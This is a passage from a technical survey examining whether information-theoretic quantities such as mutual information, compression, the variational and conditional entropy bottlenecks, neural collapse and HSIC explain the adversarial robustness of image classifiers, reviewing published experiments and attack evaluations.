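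Their training method enlarges the guaranteed radius by adding an amount proportional to L to the score of every wrong class, which forces the network to widen its margins relative to L. If this amount is very large, the best solution is a function that gives the same output for every image. Such a classifier is perfectly stable, but its output contains no label information, so by Fano's inequality it cannot be useful.

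### A worked example: the more informative feature is easier to attack

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the most informative features are the most fragile. In one version, the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has 901 coordinates. The first coordinate, A, equals the label 95% of the time. The other 900 are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1·Y and variance 1, so each has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time.

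One encoder outputs A, and another outputs B, the average of the 900 weak features. Averaging cancels most of the noise, leaving B with a mean of 0.1·Y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of B matches the label 99.87% of the time. By the calculation used earlier for cats and dogs, A contains 0.71 bits of label information and B contains at least 0.985.

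The attacker has a budget of 0.2 in the max norm and shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label. When A is correct, it moves from ±1 to ±0.8 and keeps its sign. The mean of B moves from 0.1·Y to −0.1·Y, so its sign is wrong 99.87% of the time.

| Shift in every coordinate | Accuracy using A | Accuracy using B | I(Y;Ŷ) using A | I(Y;Ŷ) using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.87% | 0.71 bits | 0.985 bits |
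| 0.1 | 95% | 50% | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.13% | 0.71 bits | 0.985 bits |

The margin condition explains the difference. Both encoders have L = 1 in the max norm, because an average cannot change by more than the largest change in the numbers averaged. The margin of A is 1, five times the attack budget of 0.2. The margin of B is usually about 0.1, and B lies more than 0.2 on the correct side of zero for only 0.13% of inputs, exactly the share still classified correctly under attack. The difference is not due to latent dimension, since both latents are one-dimensional.

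The last column also undermines Zhang and colleagues' derivation of premise 2. The derivation measures robustness by I(Y;Ŷ), the mutual information between the true and predicted labels. An attack that scatters the predictions lowers this quantity, as the shift of 0.1 does. But the shift of 0.2 reverses nearly every prediction, so the true label can still be inferred from the predicted one, and I(Y;Ŷ) returns to 0.985 bits while accuracy falls to almost zero.

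Which feature is more robust also depends on the norm. With a Euclidean budget of 2, an attacker can use all of it on A and turn +1 into −1, which reduces A's accuracy to 0%. The same budget spread over 900 weak features moves B by only 0.067, and B stays 84% accurate. Changing the norm doesn't change how much label information A or B carries, so no rule based on that information alone could get both rankings right.

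A representation that kept both A and B would have more label information than either alone, and a head could be robust by ignoring B. But no head can be both robust to the max-norm attacker and highly accurate without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of e without an attack has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so one that is normally 99% accurate is at most 19% accurate under attack.

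The factor of 19 is 0.95/0.05. When the attacker changes a +1 input, the weak features look the same as those of a −1 input, but A is still +1 in 95% of cases. A classifier that withstands the attack must output +1 for this combination. The same combination also occurs without an attack, in the 5% of −1 inputs for which A is +1, and outputting +1 for those inputs is an error. The attack makes the combination 19 times as common, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

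Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the weak features are made slightly stronger, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% on both, because the resulting classifier relies on A. One way that input dimension affects robustness is that with more weak features, each one can have a smaller mean without any loss of accuracy, and a smaller perturbation is then enough to cause misclassification.

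### Predictive but fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain many features like B. For labels of ±1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[Y·f(X)] is positive. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input:

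E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Y·f(X + δ) ] > 0.

By this definition A and B are both useful, but only A is robust at a max-norm budget of 0.2.

Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify images from non-robust features alone. They chose a target class for each training image and added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. A picture of a dog, with changes too small to notice, might have the label "cat". They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

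| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because its target labels depend on the original class. If every dog is labeled "cat", for example, the visible features of a dog predict "cat" in training and mislead the network at test time. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. By Fano's inequality, its predictions on unmodified images carry at least 0.55 bits of information about the label. The network learned to make these predictions from patterns that an attacker had added with a tiny perturbation and could just as easily remove or reverse.

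Ilyas and colleagues discuss two replies that narrow the claim. Gabriel Goh found that robust features could still account for a small amount of the test accuracy when the targets were random. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from these examples. Fragile, predictive features are therefore one cause of adversarial examples among others, which is enough for premise 2.

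In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its latent representation in an adversarially trained network matched the training image's. The new images should contain mainly the features that this network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with some robustness. When the images were made from an ordinary network's representations instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

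This second result has held up less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, report that a classifier trained on the "robust" images shows only limited robustness under AutoAttack. They also trained encoders without labels on each kind of image, using three methods (contrastive learning, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise). They then fitted a linear head to each encoder and compared its accuracy with that of an encoder trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the methods was 79% of the natural-image accuracy for the robust images and 31% for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for supervised classification but capture little about the content of an image.

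That conclusion does not weaken the case against premise 2. Label information concerns only how well Z predicts the label, so a shortcut feature can still be highly informative about the label. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, supervised training on non-robust images still reached 65% of the natural-image accuracy.

If much of the label information in Z comes from fragile features, removing some of it might even improve robustness, as *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes. Its model first forms a hypothesis about the label, and the training loss then penalises label information in the representation, on the grounds that this leaves less for an attack on the label to exploit. The paper reports a significant overall gain in robustness from the penalty. The model can still be accurate despite the limit from Fano's inequality, because its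 prediction can also use the label hypothesis. In an ordinary network, where the prediction depends on the input only through Z, the same penalty would reduce accuracy.

### Neural collapse as a test on trained networks

Real networks sometimes come close to an ideal representation by the standards of the information bottleneck. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer representations of each class gathered around their average, and the class averages became equally spaced, with equal angles between them when measured from their common centre. With ten classes, this angle approaches 96 degrees. The head then assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. The paper calls this pattern neural collapse and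 reports it in three types of network on seven datasets.

In a fully collapsed layer, every training image of a class has the same Z. With ten balanced classes, Z then contains 3.32 bits of label information, the maximum possible, and 3.32 bits of input information, the minimum needed for that much label information. No representation does better on the bottleneck objective when β is above 1. If label information determined robustness, alone or together with compression, a network close to this state should be hard to attack.

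Papyan and colleagues reported that networks became harder to fool between the point where training errors vanished and the end of training. They ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each combination of network and dataset, and measured the perturbation as a fraction of the image's length as a vector. The median rise in this fraction was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so a few combinations must account for most of the increase. The measurement also relies on a single attack.

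Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* and got a much worse result. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 until the representations of each class collapsed into a tight cluster, then attacked the training images using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the clusters. The attacked representations moved close to the cluster of a wrong class, at only a small angle from that class's average, rather than into the empty space between clusters.

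A targeted version of the attack made the network classify every image as the class after its true one. Images of class 1 were classified as class 2, images of class 2 as class 3, and so on, with the last class classified as class 1. The true label is therefore always the class before the predicted one, so I(Y;Ŷ) is still 3.32 bits at an accuracy of 0%. This repeats the reversal of B in a full-size image network.

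The margin condition explains the result. Collapse creates wide margins around the training points, but it doesn't limit how much the encoder stretches the distance between an image and its near neighbours. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) argues, more favourably, that low variation within classes implies that the learned function is flat around the data points, and that this flatness is associated with greater robustness. The paper gives a condition under which a small enough total variation rules out adversarial examples within a given radius. However, that condition limits stretching, and the networks that Su and colleagues attacked show that collapse can occur without flatness out to 8/255.

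Adversarially trained networks collapse too. Su and colleagues found that these networks' representations of clean and perturbed training images clustered around the same class averages, though the perturbed ones were more spread out. But robustness does not require collapse. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy, also produces robust networks, and their within-class variation was about ten times that of the adversarially trained ones.

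These results all concern training images. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the within-class variation measured on training data differs from the true value by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, but this gap can still be large with a finite training set. Su and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that test images do not collapse in the same way, and this failure to collapse was more severe in robustly trained networks.

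In ordinary networks, a classifier that picked the nearest class average in an early layer was still right on about 40% of the adversarial examples that fooled the full network. The attack was aimed at the final output, and one aimed at the early layer might succeed much more often, so the 40% is not a measure of robust accuracy. The result suggests that later layers amplify a perturbation that is still small in the early ones.

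### Worst-case mutual information

One way to repair premise 2 is to measure label information under attack. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reduce it to a minimum of 0.71 bits for A, and to zero for B with a shift of 0.1. This ranks A and B correctly. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses label information on an adversarial distribution in a related way. It splits the latent vector of an invertible network into a part that the classifier uses and a remainder. If the remainder has no label information under attack and adds none to the other part, then the part used for classification has all the label information in the attacked image.

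Zhu and colleagues measure information about the input instead, which does not require labels. The attacker may move every input by up to ε, which replaces X with a new random variable X′. The representation vulnerability of an encoder g is the largest loss of input information that the attacker can cause:

RV(g) = max over X′ of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ].

The worst-case mutual information is what remains, I(X;Z) − RV(g). Their Theorem 3.4 states that with M equally common classes, every head satisfies

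robust accuracy ≤ (I(X;Z) − RV(g) + log 2) / log M.

This bound is Fano's inequality applied to the attacked inputs, with the representation's information about the label replaced by its information about the input, which is at least as large. So if an attacker can make the representations of different images nearly indistinguishable, no classifier head can recover the labels.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues estimated this quantity for the final scores of several networks at a budget of 8/255. The highest worst-case value, 1.08 nats, came from an adversarially trained network. The theorem then gives a ceiling of

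(1.08 + 0.69) / 2.30 ≈ 77.0%.

The robust networks reached about 50% accuracy under PGD. For ordinary networks, both the worst-case information and the robust accuracy were close to zero. The ceiling on their robust accuracy was still about 30%, because the log 2 in the formula keeps it from going lower with ten classes. Across the networks, lower vulnerability was associated with a smaller gap between ordinary and robust accuracy.

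The 77.0% figure is an estimate, not a proven limit. A trained neural network estimates the mutual information, and a gradient search looks for the worst X′ without a guarantee of finding it. The estimates also appear too low. Without an attack, the highest estimate for ordinary networks was 1.25 nats, which by Fano's inequality would limit their accuracy to 84%. Yet even the simple convolutional network in the paper's comparison reached 86%.

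High worst-case information is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. By the data processing inequality, no encoder's output can have more of it than the raw image, yet ordinary networks that take the raw image as input are still vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues prove a closer link in a simple case with two Gaussian classes and a yes-or-no feature, where low vulnerability guarantees a small gap between ordinary and robust accuracy.

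Zhu and colleagues also used worst-case information as a training objective. They trained an encoder with a 64-dimensional latent space to maximise it on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then trained a small head with labels. Under PGD, the resulting classifier was 14.1% accurate, compared with 0.2% for one whose encoder maximised ordinary input information. When they trained the head adversarially, the accuracies rose to 31.5% and 15.1% respectively. Adversarial training of the whole network with labels reached 40.5%. Maximising worst-case information improves robustness, but they acknowledge that it does not produce strongly robust models.

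Zhu and colleagues maximise the information about the input that survives an attack, whereas bottleneck training minimises information about the input. Their success is a reason to doubt that robustness comes from compression. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) adds to this doubt by reporting that the representations of adversarially trained networks are almost invertible, so that one can reconstruct a recognisable image from them, even for kinds of images outside the training distribution. In its account, the information about the input is still present at test time, but the classifier cannot use it.

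### Penalising sensitivity with Fisher information

Pensia and colleagues keep label information in the objective and replace compression with a direct penalty on sensitivity. Their encoder is random: an image x determines a probability distribution p(z|x) from which Z is drawn. The penalty is the Fisher information,

Φ(Z|X) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(Z|X)‖² ],

which is large if small changes in the image alter the distribution of Z a lot. The robust information bottleneck then minimises

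−I(Z;Y) + β Φ(Z|X).

For a linear encoder with fixed noise, Z = WX + noise, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights in W. Larger weights increase the distances between encoded images relative to the noise, so the penalty acts much like a limit on L. Rescaling Z afterwards leaves the penalty unchanged because it rescales the noise too, but rescaling the input changes the penalty, as it should for a measure of robustness.

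Their guarantee resembles the margin condition, with probabilities in place of distances. If an image moves by a small distance r, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of Z is at most about r²Φ/2, where Φ is the penalty at that image. A prediction with a large enough margin, here the gap in probability between the two most likely labels, then stays the same. For small budgets, the share of inputs whose predictions hold everywhere within ε is at least approximately

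P(margin > √η) − ε²Φ(Z|X)/η

for any positive η. Wide margins raise the guarantee and sensitivity lowers it. The penalty averages over inputs, though. Zhu and colleagues object that it captures only average sensitivity to very small changes, while an attacker looks for the worst change within a budget of fixed size.

Pensia and colleagues compare their objective with the standard information bottleneck on two Gaussian classes centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variance 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.2 along the vertical. The single direction most informative about the label is almost vertical, because there is less noise that way. A classifier that uses it is 99% accurate, but its accuracy falls to about 50% when an attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.1. A classifier that uses a diagonal direction is only 91% accurate without an attack but about 62% accurate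 under the same attack.

Tightening the standard bottleneck's limit on input information never changed the encoded direction. It only added noise to the same fragile feature. A heavier Fisher penalty turned the direction towards the diagonal. A limit on Fisher information also limits input information, so a representation that is robust in this sense is also compressed. However, the Gaussian example shows that a compressed representation need not be robust.

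The results on real images are modest. On MNIST, Pensia and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 and ten random starts per image. A one-layer network without the penalty was 14.3% accurate under this attack, and accuracy rose as the penalty grew. The standard bottleneck reached at most 8% in the same set-up. A deeper network was 2.6% accurate without the penalty and improved until the penalty was too heavy for it to classify well. Under PGD, the deeper network showed the same trend with lower accuracies, and Pensia and colleagues report that stronger attacks could defeat the classifier.

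## Training compressed representations and testing them under strong attacks

Neither label information nor compression guarantees robustness, but a network trained to combine the two could still be robust in practice. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at Google reported that such networks withstood attacks far better than ordinary ones. One of these researchers later took part in a stricter evaluation, in which most of the advantage disappeared.

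### The Variational Information Bottleneck

The exact bottleneck objective is too hard to compute for a large network, and in a deterministic one the input information is constant or infinite. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the encoder random and replaced the objective with a bound that ordinary training can minimise. Their method, the Variational Information Bottleneck (VIB), handles a training image x in four steps:

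1. The encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each coordinate of Z.
2. The network draws noise e from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)·e.
3. The classifier head turns z into label probabilities q(y|z).
4. The loss adds a penalty to the head's log loss:

loss = E[−log q(y|z)] + β · KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ).

Here p(z|x) is the normal distribution that the encoder produces for this image, and r(z) is the prior, a standard normal distribution used for every image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A large β means strong compression, the opposite of its effect in Tishby and Zaslavsky's formula.

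The log loss of any head is at least H(Y|Z), so H(Y) minus the log loss is a lower bound on the label information. The penalty, averaged over all images, equals

I(X;Z) + KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ),

where p(z) is the distribution of Z across all images. The second term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the input information. Together these give

loss ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + β I(X;Z).

H(Y) does not depend on the network, so the rest of the right-hand side is the bottleneck objective, and a low loss guarantees that this objective is also low.

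For a single coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image has no penalty and carries no information. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. The encoder therefore produces a clear signal only where this lowers the log loss by more than β times the penalty.

Alemi and colleagues do not rely on premise 1. They point out that copying the input (Z = X) would be enough if the only aim were to maximise label information. They argue instead that noise helps robustness. Each image corresponds to a cloud of latent points instead of a single point, which should make it harder to pass "small, idiosyncratic perturbations" through the bottleneck. If a perturbation moves the mean by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the old and new clouds overlap almost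 completely, so the head's output can hardly change. Training the head to classify noisy samples correctly also pushes the clouds of different classes apart, which widens the latent margins.

The weakness in this reasoning is that training does not directly limit L, the stretching factor from the margin condition. Training computes the loss only on unperturbed images, so μ(x) may still move far when x changes slightly.

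### The original evidence

On MNIST, VIB reduced a small network's test error from 1.38% to 1.13%. Alemi and colleagues attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a wrong label. On 1,000 test images, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the deterministic network's accuracy to 0%, while VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. The VIB networks remained surprisingly robust even as β approached zero, where the loss no longer encourages compression. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to their classifier being approximately quadratic rather than linear. If so, some of the measured robustness did not come from compression.

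The ImageNet experiment used a VIB network trained on features that a large pretrained network had extracted from about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With β = 0.01, the VIB network was 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a deterministic version, and its representation kept only an estimated 45 bits or so of information about the input. The attacker tried to get 30 correctly classified images misclassified as "soccer ball". This worked for all 30 images against the deterministic network and for 17 against VIB. The average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 43.3 for VIB and 6.5 for the deterministic network.

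The other 13 attacks also changed the label, but to a class other than "soccer ball". The VIB network therefore classified none of the 30 attacked images correctly, which gives it a robust accuracy of zero on them by the usual standard. The only remaining evidence of robustness is the size of the perturbations, and this is good evidence only if the attack found nearly the smallest ones that exist. If the gradients guide the search poorly, the attack ends with a larger perturbation than necessary.

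### The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, made a stronger claim for a successor to VIB, the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB). VIB's penalty also charges for information that Z ought to keep, because whatever Z holds about the label is information about the input as well:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

CEB penalises only the last term, which is what Z reveals about the image beyond its class. With a suitable weight, the exact objective is the same as before, but the bound on it is tighter. Each class y has its own prior, a normal distribution with a learned centre c(y), and the noise always has a standard deviation of 1. The average penalty then simplifies to

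½ e^(−ρ) ‖f(x) − c(y)‖²,

where f(x) is the encoder's output before the noise and a lower ρ means stronger compression.

CEB adds noise to the last hidden layer during training and pulls each image's representation towards the centre of its class. Fischer and Alemi switch the noise off at test time, so it cannot directly block a perturbation. The pull towards class centres resembles neural collapse, and the collapsed networks that Su and colleagues attacked had no robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255.

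Fischer and Alemi trained CEB networks on CIFAR-10 at 25 values of ρ, without any adversarial examples. The eight networks with the lowest ρ performed at chance. Many of the others were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the kind of attack that network had been trained against. These CEB networks were also about 94% to 95% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network and 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, CEB raised the accuracy of a 152-layer network under a targeted PGD attack from below 1% to about 16%.

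Some of the paper's other results should have raised doubts. The CIFAR-10 networks had no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network. With it, CEB networks of the same design rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the max-norm attack. An ordinary network with no defence scored 66% under a Euclidean PGD attack, higher than the adversarially trained network's 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new kind of attack. Another possible explanation is that PGD missed adversarial examples for the undefended network.

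### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova and colleagues, with Alemi as a co-author, repeated these experiments and checked for gradient obfuscation. On MNIST, they trained ten VIB networks for each value of β. Under the one-step attack, VIB again did much better than the deterministic baseline. But at ε = 0.5 its accuracy was above the 10% expected from guessing, so it failed the solid-grey check for gradient obfuscation.

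They then ran 40-step PGD at ε = 0.2 against the VIB networks with β = 0.01, the value that had done best under the one-step attack. As they added random restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero. At the smaller budget of 0.1, with enough restarts, the VIB networks had lower robust accuracy than the deterministic baseline.

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, found the same reversal on MNIST with convolutional networks. The table shows accuracy for an undefended network and for standard VIB.

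| Budget ε | One step, undefended | One step, VIB | 40-step PGD, undefended | 40-step PGD, VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.6% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| 0.10 | 91.0% | 96.5% | 87.4% | 43.3% |
| 0.15 | 89.8% | 95.5% | 64.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.20 | 88.7% | 94.2% | 22.9% | 0.03% |

VIB does better than the other network at every budget under the one-step attack but worse at every budget under PGD, so the one-step attack alone would have given the wrong ranking. The two networks did not have identical layers, so the bottleneck may not account for the whole difference.

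On CIFAR-10, undefended networks can look robust even under multi-step attacks. Under 20-step PGD from a single start, some of Korshunova and colleagues' deterministic networks, trained without any defence, beat the 45.8% reported for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Qian and colleagues' undefended network scored 46.4% under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.03. The scores of VIB and CEB under such attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

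Korshunova and colleagues next used a stronger ensemble of attacks. It first ran AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD with two loss functions, each with five restarts of 100 steps. It then ran MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one by one, with ten restarts of 200 steps. The deterministic networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, and the best network reached 15.8%. The researchers excluded runs that collapsed to chance during training, and clean accuracy in the remaining runs was above 90%.

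The best CEB network's robust accuracy was well above zero but far below that of adversarially trained networks, and as the best of many runs it is not typical. Its true robust accuracy may also be lower than 15.8%. The three attacks that Korshunova and colleagues list all use gradients, and they acknowledge that unreliable gradients may explain part of the variation between seeds. When they plotted this network's loss around individual test images, they found large flat areas, where gradients give an attack little guidance. Adversarially trained networks typically have smooth loss surfaces that are not flat. They also point out that a bottleneck loss does not penalise errors on perturbed images, so training can leave the decision boundaries close to the data.

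### Two toy problems

Korshunova and colleagues built a problem with two features to see what VIB learns when the right answer is known. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is uniform between 0 and 10 when the label is +1 and between −10 and 0 when it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. The second feature, x₂, lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the label only 90% of the time.

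The sign of x₁ carries the full 1 bit of label information. The sign of x₂ carries 0.53 bits on its own and adds nothing once the sign of x₁ is known. An ideal bottleneck encoder would therefore keep only the sign of x₁. This would also be the robust choice, because an attacker who can move each feature by 1 can flip the sign of x₂ on every input but the sign of x₁ on only a tenth of them.

The trained VIB classifier used x₂ as well as x₁, which made it vulnerable to an attack that shifts x₂ by 1 against the label. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, the approximate objective or the conflict between its two terms could be responsible, and they acknowledge that there may be reasons they do not yet understand. The noise may also contribute, because when x₁ is close to zero, a noisy copy of it no longer reveals its sign, and x₂ then helps to predict the label. VIB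 training is therefore not guaranteed to find a robust solution, even when that solution is optimal for the bottleneck objective.

They also tried the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, this time with 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label. They expected compression to make VIB concentrate on the robust feature. But the exact objective favours the weak features, because their average again holds more label information than the robust feature. VIB was more robust than a linear classifier when the encoder's noise was on at test time, but not when it used only the encoder's mean. In the original VIB experiments, switching off the noise had made no noticeable difference.

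Korshunova and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that gradient obfuscation probably inflated the earlier results. They call their experiments "inconclusive" on whether bottleneck models are more robust than undefended ones, because some CEB networks beat the CIFAR-10 baseline under the strongest attack. They still think the idea deserves more work, perhaps combined with adversarial training.

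### Later tests

Korshunova and colleagues asked for basic obfuscation checks in all future work on bottleneck robustness, but later papers have not always included them. In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) derived a tighter bound than VIB's by adding a term that discourages overconfident predictions. They report that both VIB and their version substantially improve robustness on ImageNet, but for images they used only the two attacks that Alemi and colleagues had used in 2016. A tighter bound makes training follow the bottleneck objective more closely, but that objective contains no measure of distance between images.

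*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) applies the idea to networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. The encoder replaces each part of Z with an entry from a learned codebook, which is supposed to filter out small perturbations. The paper reports a significant gain in robustness under the one-step attack and PGD. But choosing a codebook entry is a discrete step, and operations without a usable derivative are a known source of gradient obfuscation, so an attack that needs no gradients would be a better test.

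AutoAttack includes such an attack. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022), Hua, Yan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on plain VIB, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, as a comparison for their own method.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, VIB | AutoAttack, undefended | AutoAttack, VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 88.1% | 91.9% | 0% | 18.6% |
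| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 91.2% | 92.7% | 0% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.3% | 92.5% | 0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 70.1% | 56.5% | 0% | 8.5% |

This is the best evidence that VIB adds some robustness, and on CIFAR-10 it didn't reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 14 percentage points. The robustness gain is also small compared with that from adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy was 22.8% with VIB and 61.2% with adversarial training.

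Even these numbers may be unreliable. A one-step attack without access to the VIB network reduced its accuracy to 39.4%, while the same attack with full access reduced it only to 41.9%. Black-box attacks that do more damage than white-box ones are one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of obfuscation. Hua and colleagues checked for obfuscation in their own method but not in plain VIB. The 61.2% for adversarial training is also suspiciously high for a network as simple as AlexNet, since Mądry and colleagues' network kept only 47% at almost the same budget when Athalye and colleagues tested it.

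A newer AutoAttack test is less favourable to compression. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in a network's training data. One of these, Mutual Information Defense, penalises the mutual information between the images and an intermediate layer, much as VIB does. At a perturbation budget of about 8/255, networks with this defence reached at most 0.4% accuracy, and undefended ones reached 0%.

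At a budget of 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level, the penalty's effect depended on the dataset. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, it reduced robust accuracy from 12.2% to 0.6% in one network and from 19.4% to 9.3% in another. On CelebA, which also contains celebrity faces, it raised robust accuracy from 5.0% to 13.9% and from 8.4% to 16.8%. At a budget of 0.0005, the penalised network was less accurate in all four comparisons. Torp and colleagues argue that such penalties push a network towards the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. That account fits the FaceScrub results better than the CelebA results at 0.0025.

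## Information terms added to adversarial training

Bottleneck training alone gave little robustness under strong attacks, and Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining it with adversarial training. Several groups have done so by adding a term to the adversarial loss that raises or lowers some measure of information. Adversarial training already makes a network fairly robust, so such a term is useful only if it adds robustness over the same training without it. The usual baselines are TRADES, MART (which gives more weight to images the network misclassifies), and plain adversarial training with PGD.

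### A kernel measure in place of mutual information

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is much easier to estimate. HSIC uses kernels, functions that score how similar two points are. For latent vectors, the kernel is Gaussian, with a score of 1 for identical points that falls towards 0 with distance. For labels, the score is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. HSIC is large when pairs of images with similar latent vectors also tend to have the same label. The estimate from a batch of n images is

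HSIC(Y,Z) ≈ tr(K_Z H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²,

where K_Z and K_Y are the tables of similarity scores for all pairs, multiplying by H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries.

Unlike mutual information, HSIC depends on the distances between latent points. Suppose half of all images show cats and half show dogs, and an encoder sends every cat to one latent point and every dog to another. If the similarity score of the two points is c, HSIC(Y,Z) = (1 − c)/4. With the points three kernel widths apart, c is about 0.01 and HSIC is 0.247. With the points a tenth of a width apart, c is 0.995 and HSIC is about 0.001. The mutual information between label and latent is 1 bit in both cases. Raising HSIC with the label therefore pushes the classes apart in latent space. As in VIB, this widens the latent margin but does not limit how much the encoder stretches a small change in the image.

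The method, called HBaR, minimises

classification loss + λₓ Σ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λᵧ Σ HSIC(Y,Zⱼ),

where the sums run over the network's layers. The classification loss can be ordinary or adversarial, but the HSIC terms always use unperturbed images.

Wang and colleagues argue that lowering HSIC(X,Z) makes the network less sensitive to perturbations. Their theorem, for Gaussian inputs and two classes, bounds the average change in the output under a small perturbation by a multiple of HSIC(X,Z). They acknowledge that real images are not Gaussian. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the average slope of the output, in which upward and downward slopes cancel, and then uses this as a bound on the average steepness. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, cos(100x) has an average slope of zero but is steep almost everywhere.

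Their ablation on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18 network, a budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training.

| Training loss | HSIC(Y,Z) in the last hidden layer | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| With the label term | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| With the input term | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| With both terms | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

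The second row is close to a direct test of premise 2, with HSIC in place of mutual information. Dependence on the label nearly doubled, and robust accuracy fell. With the input term alone, the network did no better than guessing, so the label term seems useful mainly for preventing this collapse.

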